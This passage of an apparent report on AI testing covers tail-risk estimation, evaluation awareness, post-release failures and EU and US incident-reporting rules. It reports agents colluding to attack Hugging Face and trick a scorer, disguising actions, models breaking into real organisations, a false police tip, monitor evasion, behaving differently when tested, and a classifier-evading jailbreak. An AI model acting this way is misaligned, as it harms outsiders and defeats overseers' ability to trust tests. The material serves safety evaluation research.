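To save computing time, most of these tests calculated the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, although it could phrase the same information in many other ways. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a revealing keyword. Its forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The researchers made forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, so the method's accuracy at billions of questions is unknown. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source. Attackers who adapt their questions could make the true risk much higher than the method predicts.

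The method needs good estimates of very small probabilities, and getting them by asking the same question repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a single answer can fail to reveal that a model sometimes complies with a harmful request. They sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five fairly small, openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely answers, each complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of them and Qwen with 64%.

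Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the same probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They altered the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the difference:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × Σ [*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

*k* is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe version. *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the chances that the original and unsafe versions, respectively, give answer *x*, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer. The estimated risk is then 100/500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

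The technique requires access to the model's internal workings. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the request's risk in general. Estimates for many requests were more useful, and extreme value theory could extend them to predict the average and worst risks on new requests.

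### Recognising a test

Repeated questions and larger samples won't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. To study this evaluation awareness, researchers need to measure separately whether a test is recognisable, whether the model reasons about being tested, and whether that reasoning changes what it does.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of the model's work and asking whether each was a test or real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or doing homework.

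The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In another search, they looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of transcripts | Labelled as tests | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
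|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | Over 99.9% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task. The mathematics row shows why the measures must stay separate, since nearly every transcript there was recognisable as a test but the model seldom reasoned about oversight. It probably had little reason to, because knowing a question comes from an exam doesn't change the answer.

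Simulated conversations looked almost exactly like real ones on the first measure, which is a major advantage of replaying real conversations. But ordinary chats rarely give a model the chance to sabotage a safety check or copy itself to another computer. To learn what it would do with that chance, researchers usually have to invent the situation, which can make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

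### Changing behaviour because of a test

Williams and colleagues also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate from 0 to 100 how much metagaming had influenced its decisions. The average rating was 50.5 in tests for scheming, 72.7 in tests for reward hacking and 0.08 in real conversations. Much of that gap arises because metagaming is rare in real conversations. The ratings also depend on another model's interpretation and do not show what GPT-5.2 would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

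An experiment can measure this more directly by changing only what the model is told about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports such an experiment with a honeypot, a task that tempts the model to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

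The warning strongly affected the newer model but hardly affected the older one. A developer that tested Fable 5.2 in an obviously artificial setting could therefore greatly underestimate how often it cheats. But the experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and its author calls the results very tentative. The 34% may also understate cheating in real use, because the model may have suspected it was being tested even without the warning.

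The same author noticed a related pattern in a wider set of honeypots. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in about 30%, which made Fable look far more honest. But Fable exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of a programming task. The author tentatively concludes that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable is mainly better at avoiding recognisable traps.

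*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines the model's internal signals during an automated audit, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly those signals show awareness of a test. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is linked to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

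According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audit understated the danger in real use if the awareness made Mythos more careful, but overstated it if Mythos took more risks because it thought nothing was at stake. An experiment like peralice's, repeated over many tasks, could estimate the direction and size of the effect.

### What recent system cards report

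OpenAI's recent system cards report growing evaluation awareness. According to the news site Forkast, the GPT-5.6 Sol card reports more metagaming in that model's written reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. Forkast also reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

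OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues that the similar scores are a bad sign because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot confirm it, because they would look the same if the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

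The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes evaluation awareness harder to track, because many measurements of it depend on what a model writes. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in written reasoning as training continues. If a model stops writing that it suspects it is being tested but still acts on that suspicion, its measured awareness will fall, but its test results will be just as misleading.

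## What tests of released language models caught and missed

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.4 that outsiders can compare with the model's later behaviour, but few developers do this. Most public evidence on how well tests of language models work comes from companies' own accounts of particular failures. These accounts can show in detail how a fault got past the tests, but each company chose which failures to explain and how much to reveal.

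### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks the company ran before releasing the update. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality. Experts talked to the model. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also questions about subjects such as suicide. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions.

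The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. No test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked the experts to look for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some experts still said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

This was mainly a case nobody had tested. It also comes close to a known problem that the company accepted, but the experts had noticed only a vague change without identifying the fault.

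A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so OpenAI was partly training and testing the model on the same kind of approval. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

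By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's internal monitoring had made the fault clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a launch over problems such as deception even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Relying on those impressions could catch faults for which no test exists yet. It could also block good models, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often experts have similar doubts about models that turn out well.

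### Faults that arrived after the tests

A model can also pass its tests and then get worse because of faults in the systems that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults, which affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and up to 16% in the worst hour |
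| Some servers had a faulty setting | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a hidden fault in the software that prepares Claude for Google's chips | From late August; Anthropic withdrew the code on 4 and 12 September | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand and released changes to a small group of users first, but none of this revealed the decline. Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports looked like the usual complaints until late that month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

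The first fault was too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 questions right, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and the model got all of those wrong, its score would fall by less than one point. Yet about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. They send many messages, and after one went to the wrong servers, the follow-ups usually did too.

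The third fault came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Ordinary software can therefore also behave differently under inspection, without any awareness of being tested. A workaround for an earlier problem had hidden the fault since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

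All three faults came from changes to the system after Anthropic had tested the models. Anthropic's main remedies were more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the servers that customers use.

xAI's chatbot Grok failed much more visibly in July 2025. On 7 July, xAI changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. The company told it not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Within a day, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users shared the replies widely, and xAI withdrew the update after about 16 hours.

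xAI said that the underlying language model was not the cause. Its engineers identified the lines responsible by experimenting with different versions of the instructions, which they could have done before the change went live. A few hundred trial replies to recent posts might well have been enough. In May 2025, someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it had begun raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI had a review process for such changes, but the person responsible had bypassed it.

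### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents gained access to the company's servers. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it.

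Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and analysed more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators' findings also cast doubt on the benchmark's results. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat. A broken question normally just distorts a score, but here it contributed to an attack on another company. The agents also shared what they learned, so their results were not independent of each other, although the usual margin of error assumes they are. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its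 actions. The disguises were small in scale, but testers can no longer fully trust such transcripts.

The models included GPT-5.6 Sol. US officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, the day these experiments began, so they could not have considered the attack when making their decision.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

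The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, eventually reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

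Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first search had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. By September it had identified two recurring alignment problems: a tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. The difference matters for later users because repairing a faulty connection during testing does not stop a reckless model from acting recklessly once it is in use.

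The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with a connection it had deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the institute's hacking test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. The model's hacking safeguards were switched off and it had been told to break into something, so the rate does not show what ordinary customers would see.

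Harm also occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one test on randomly selected websites, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site's filters marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip was dated 18 July and that Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

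A capable AI agent can cause harm during testing, but testing duties are mostly designed for harm that comes afterwards. Testers often switch off safeguards to measure everything a model can do, before anyone knows how capable it is. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it reported in July, so in that respect the test was more dangerous than the released models.

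The incidents also show that evaluation awareness can make models behave worse. Fable 5.2 cheated less in the honeypot experiment when the prompt said it was being tested, but the models in Anthropic's hacking tests were more willing to attack because they believed they were in a simulation. Tests can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is if it behaves recklessly only when it thinks nothing is at stake. But an agent in ordinary use could also mistake a real task for a simulation.

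Cutting the internet connection is the simplest remedy. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Anthropic has switched it off for all internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring works. But customers' agents do use the internet, and a model may more easily recognise an artificial network as a test. A monitored connection is a possible compromise. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly, ends the task and alerts a person. Some tests need no live connection, such as checking whether a model will submit a false police tip, which a tester can do with a copy of the website.

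### Flaws that developers fixed and models they held back

Developers have also described flaws that outside testers found before release. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had attacked early versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers, and Anthropic redesigned that part of its defences instead of blocking only that attack. The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also led to changes before release, but the institute could not verify the final version.

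In another case, the testers found the flaws only after release. The US centre CAISI used early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product in July 2025. It found two weaknesses that OpenAI's engineers initially thought nobody could exploit. When CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The early access and quick fix could easily lead a user to mistake this for a successful test before release.

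Tests can also reveal a tendency that later returns. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to certain customers, Anthropic said it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. A later model in the same family, Mythos 5, took such actions in the hacking tests. Anthropic had already detected this kind of failure, but it had not anticipated that its own tests would give the model a chance to harm outsiders.

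Tests may have caught the most serious problems in models that the public has never used. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, pausing some training and giving some models to selected partners first. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

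If that reporting is right, tests before release found serious problems and the companies acted on them. But neither company has published the test results that worried employees, so outsiders cannot tell which tests found the problems or whether the models would have caused harm in use. Withholding a model removes only part of the risk. Staff can still use it for their own work, and the attack on Hugging Face happened inside a developer's testing programme. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

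### What it would take to calculate a catch rate

No published study appears to measure what share of language models' failures tests found before release. OpenAI's forecasting study comes closest. It found calculator hacking in a simulated release, but only in hindsight and at one company.

Studies of incidents usually start from the failure, and researchers seldom have the earlier test reports. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 AI failures documented in court papers, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts. In 53% of them, the organisation's monitoring and evaluation had raised no alarm, and people found the fault through a complaint, an audit or a manual check. The sample is small and covers only failures that eventually became public. The true share could be higher, because failures that nobody noticed are missing. Bajaj did not compare the failures with tests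 before release, so the other 47% does not show how often those tests catch failures.

Bajaj also cites a study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in use. No standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of the agent's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The study is useful evidence about metrics, but it does not show how often a developer's full set of tests would have missed the same problems.

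Incident databases also now mix failures in use with failures during tests. The AI Incident Database has an entry on Mythos Preview that draws on Anthropic's system card and includes a report of the model escaping a test environment. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists the break-ins at three organisations, but not the fourth, which Anthropic disclosed later. A researcher who counted every entry as a failure that tests had missed would therefore overcount those failures.

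To calculate a catch rate, a researcher would need a list of the faults testers found before each release and a list of the faults found afterwards. Suppose testers find 40 faults, and ten more appear in the first year. If three of the ten came from later changes to the system, the tests missed seven, and the catch rate is 40 ÷ (40 + 7), or about 85%. Both lists would have to use the same definition of a fault and include how serious each one was, because 40 spelling mistakes should not outweigh one dangerous answer. The researcher would also need a rule for partial warnings, such as the experts' unease about GPT-4o, which could count as a catch or a miss.

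The hardest part is establishing whether a fault was present during testing. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigations to record which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and to look for root causes in training. Investigators could use those records to distinguish a fault in the tested model from one introduced by a later change, as with Grok. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

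Some faults will never be found, so even complete lists would make the tests look better than they are. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake, could help estimate how many faults are missing. Two teams test the same model separately. If the second team finds 20 faults and the first had already found 16 of those, the first team's catch rate is about 80%. If the first team found 40 faults in all, the model probably has about 50, and the two teams together have found 44 of them.

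The estimate assumes that the two teams find faults independently. In practice both will tend to find the easy faults, as Timm and colleagues saw when experts and random combinations of attacks mostly exploited the same weak areas. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated catch rate too high. Even so, a developer could usefully make this estimate before release. After fixing all 44 faults that the two teams found, it could expect about six others, and probably more, to remain for users to find.

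## Monitoring and reassessing risk after release

Some faults will survive any test, and new ones will appear as a system and its surroundings change. Suppose a job site changes the format in which it exports résumés, and the résumé ranker starts to misread some applicants' qualifications. To deal with this, the provider works through a loop:

1. Collect data. Each week, reviewers compare a random sample of résumés with what the ranker extracted from them.
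2. Detect a change. The share of misread résumés rises above a limit that the provider chose in advance.
3. Find the cause. Engineers sort the errors by source, and most come from one job site.
4. Reassess the risk. The provider estimates how many applicants lost a place on a shortlist, and whether most belonged to one group.
5. Act. The provider corrects the software, restricts the ranker to formats it can read, or withdraws it.
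6. Retest. The provider repeats its earlier tests on the new version, with résumés in the new format added, and goes back to collecting data.

The fourth step is still necessary after engineers know the cause, because correcting the software helps only future applicants. Employers can reconsider the people they wrongly rejected only if the provider works out who they were.

### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

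Article 72 of the AI Act makes this kind of monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the Act does not specify how many cases to check or how often. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems.

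Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The ranker could cause a serious incident if its rankings breach discrimination law. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and usually no later than 15 days after learning about the incident.

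The provider must then investigate, reassess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If an authority finds that a system breaks the Act's rules, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of at most 15 working days. An authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous.

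It is less clear when a decline in accuracy becomes a serious incident. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that autumn. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft lists significant drops in accuracy among possible incidents or malfunctions. To count as a serious incident under the Act's definition, a drop would still have to lead to one of the listed harms. If the ranker became worse for all applicants equally, its provider might not have to report it.

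A correction that counts as a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even if only existing customers will use the new version. If a system keeps learning after release, the Act does not count changes to it as substantial modifications when the provider determined them in advance and described them in its original documentation. The FDA's advance approval of planned updates is similar. The ranker's provider might state that monthly retraining on recruiters' choices will keep accuracy between 86% and 90%. A fall to 82% would be outside the plan.

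### Deadlines for the most capable models

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to monitor their models after release. Samwald and colleagues list possible methods, including user feedback, bug bounties and searches of social media for signs of misuse. Developers must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, and usually cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

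A developer may have to reassess a model when new evidence emerges. It must update its report to the AI Office if, for example, a serious incident or near miss undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. If a planned change to a model would trigger an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

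The Code's deadlines for a first incident report largely match those in Article 73:

| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable models (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

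Under the Code, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The developer can therefore send a quick, incomplete first report and provide its analysis of the causes later.

Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Herbosch argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The first question suggests that the Commission did not already have a full count.

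### Incident reports in three US states

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

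New York's reporting period depends on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar test in Illinois. Developers in California and Illinois must alert a public safety authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the Illinois start date, and a KPMG comparison is the source for the recipients in California and New York.

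A report made within 72 hours may reach officials while they can still limit the damage, but the developer will often not know the cause by then. With 15 days, the developer can explain more, though the warning may come too late to help. The EU Code's series of reports allows for both an early warning and a fuller explanation later.

The state laws cover a narrower set of harms than the EU's. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the main ones in Illinois are certain unauthorised access to a model's files, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad financial advice would probably not qualify.

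The public will see little of what developers report in California. CalMatters (2025) notes that people cannot obtain the reports through public records requests, and that companies' trade secrets may be redacted even in the versions legislators see. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). Researchers can use it to judge tests only if it links each incident to what the developer tested beforehand.

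Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires independent audits of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to do so. An auditor could check whether a developer has a working process for finding incidents, which a regulator cannot learn from the reports it receives.

### How many cases it takes to notice a rise

Error rates vary from week to week by chance, so the provider needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, provides one. The provider plots the error rate each week and investigates if it goes above a control limit, commonly three standard errors above the normal rate:

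limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the normal error rate and *n* is the number of cases checked each week. Suppose the ranker normally misreads 2% of résumés and reviewers check 1,000 a week. The limit is 3.3%, so 34 or more errors in a week would set off an alarm. If the error rate has not changed, a false alarm will happen about once in eight years.

Now the job site changes its format and the true error rate rises to 3%. Reviewers will find about 30 errors in a typical week, which is still below the limit. The table shows how the number of checks affects the chance of noticing the rise.

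| Résumés checked each week | Control limit | Chance of an alarm in any one week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.9% | 12% | 8 weeks |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 25% | 4 weeks |
| 2,000 | 2.9% | 57% | Under 2 weeks |
| 4,100 | 2.7% | About 90% | Just over 1 week |

The last row comes from a formula for the number of checks that gives a 90% chance of an alarm within a week, where *q* is the new error rate:

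*n* = [(3√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 1.28√(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*q* − *p*)]²

With *p* at 2% and *q* at 3%, this gives about 4,100 checks. At two minutes per résumé, doing them in a week takes about 137 hours, or the work of three or four people. A provider that can make only 1,000 checks a week will wait four weeks on average. If employers send the ranker 50,000 résumés a week, it will have misread about 2,000 more than usual by then.

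The provider can shorten the average wait without more checks by adding up small excesses of errors over several weeks. For example, it could keep a running total that starts at zero. Each week it adds the number of errors and subtracts 25, setting the total to zero if the result is negative. It investigates when the total passes 10. With 1,000 checks a week, false alarms would be about as rare as before, but the average wait would fall from four weeks to about three.

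The provider should choose both its measure and its limit before an alarm occurs. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that false positives were more common for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same chance of reoffending in every group. ProPublica and the developer reached opposite conclusions because they used different definitions of fairness.

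### When correct answers arrive late or never

Reviewers can check in two minutes whether the ranker misread a qualification. It is much harder to establish whether it put the best nurse first, because reviewers learn how a hired nurse performs only months later and never learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

One substitute is for the provider of a résumé ranker to compare this month's résumés with those in its original test, using, for example, the population stability index. For each category of résumé, the provider calculates (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share), then adds the results. If one file format grows from 5% of résumés to 20%, the index is about 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves attention and anything above 0.25 is a major change. The index needs no correct answers and can give a warning on the first day. But it may rise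 even when the ranker handles the new format well, and it will not detect a change in which answers are correct. If a nursing regulator stops recognising a certificate, the résumés may look the same as before while the ranker's scores for them become wrong.

Human reviewers can judge a sample of outputs without waiting for results. The sample needs to be random, because reviewing only complaints will miss faults that nobody noticed. Reviewers may defer to the ranker's score if they see it first, so the provider should hide it until the reviewers have judged the output themselves.

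Automated graders can check far more cases, but their mistakes make a change harder to see. Suppose a grader catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct results. If the true error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the measured rate will rise from 6.7% to 7.55%. To have a 90% chance of noticing that change in a week, the provider would need about 16,400 cases instead of 4,100. That may still be cheaper than human review. However, if the provider updates the grader, the measured rate may jump even though the ranker has not changed. The provider could measure how much of the jump comes from the grader by running the old and new graders on the same cases for a week.

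Users can report failures that no one thought to monitor, but only if they can see them. People who used the flattering version of GPT-4o could tell that something was wrong, whereas a rejected job applicant sees neither the score nor the other candidates and so has little to report.

### How long detection has taken

In several of the cases described earlier, it is possible to estimate how long a fault lasted before someone identified it.

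| Failure | Time to detection | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Grok praised Hitler (2025) | Under a day | Users shared its posts |
| GPT-4o flattered users (2025) | 2 to 3 days | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers (2025) | About 3 weeks until an investigation began | User complaints |
| Claude sent police a false tip (2026) | 72 days | Anthropic's own search |
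| Claude broke into an outside system during a test (January 2026) | About 6 months or more | Anthropic's second search of its records |
| Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases at one hospital (in use from 2018) | Up to 3 years | A study by outside researchers |

These cases are too few to give a typical delay, and they exclude failures that nobody has detected. The public failures were detected within days, while the less visible ones took weeks or years. People found the failures in the last three rows by going back through old records.

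The reporting deadlines would not have shortened most of these delays. Under Article 73, the 15 days start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that takes 72 days to notice one can still report it on time. A strict deadline also gives companies a slight reason not to look closely for incidents. Article 72 is meant to counter that by making monitoring compulsory, but a regulator will find it hard to enforce without a minimum sample or a time limit for detecting incidents.

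### Incidents that nobody reports

Incident databases contain only problems that people notice and then choose, or are required, to report. Voluntary reporting can miss almost all problems. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office estimated that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report serious cases, so the figure is out of date.

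In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's adverse event data for about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. The data had missing information, and the system is designed for distinct events, such as a pump stopping. A model that gradually starts to overlook more tumours produces no such event, and a doctor who sees one missed tumour cannot tell whether the model has become worse.

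Victims may not know that an incident happened. Two organisations had not noticed the break-ins by Anthropic's models, so an incident database that relied on reports from victims would have had no record of either case.

Under-reporting also makes trends unreliable. Suppose a chatbot makes 200 serious errors a month and users report 5% of them, or ten. If a news story makes users twice as likely to report errors, the number of reports will double even though the chatbot is no worse. Random sampling avoids this problem because the provider decides how many cases to check. User reports are therefore better for discovering new kinds of failure than for estimating how often failures occur.

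### Limited release as a further test

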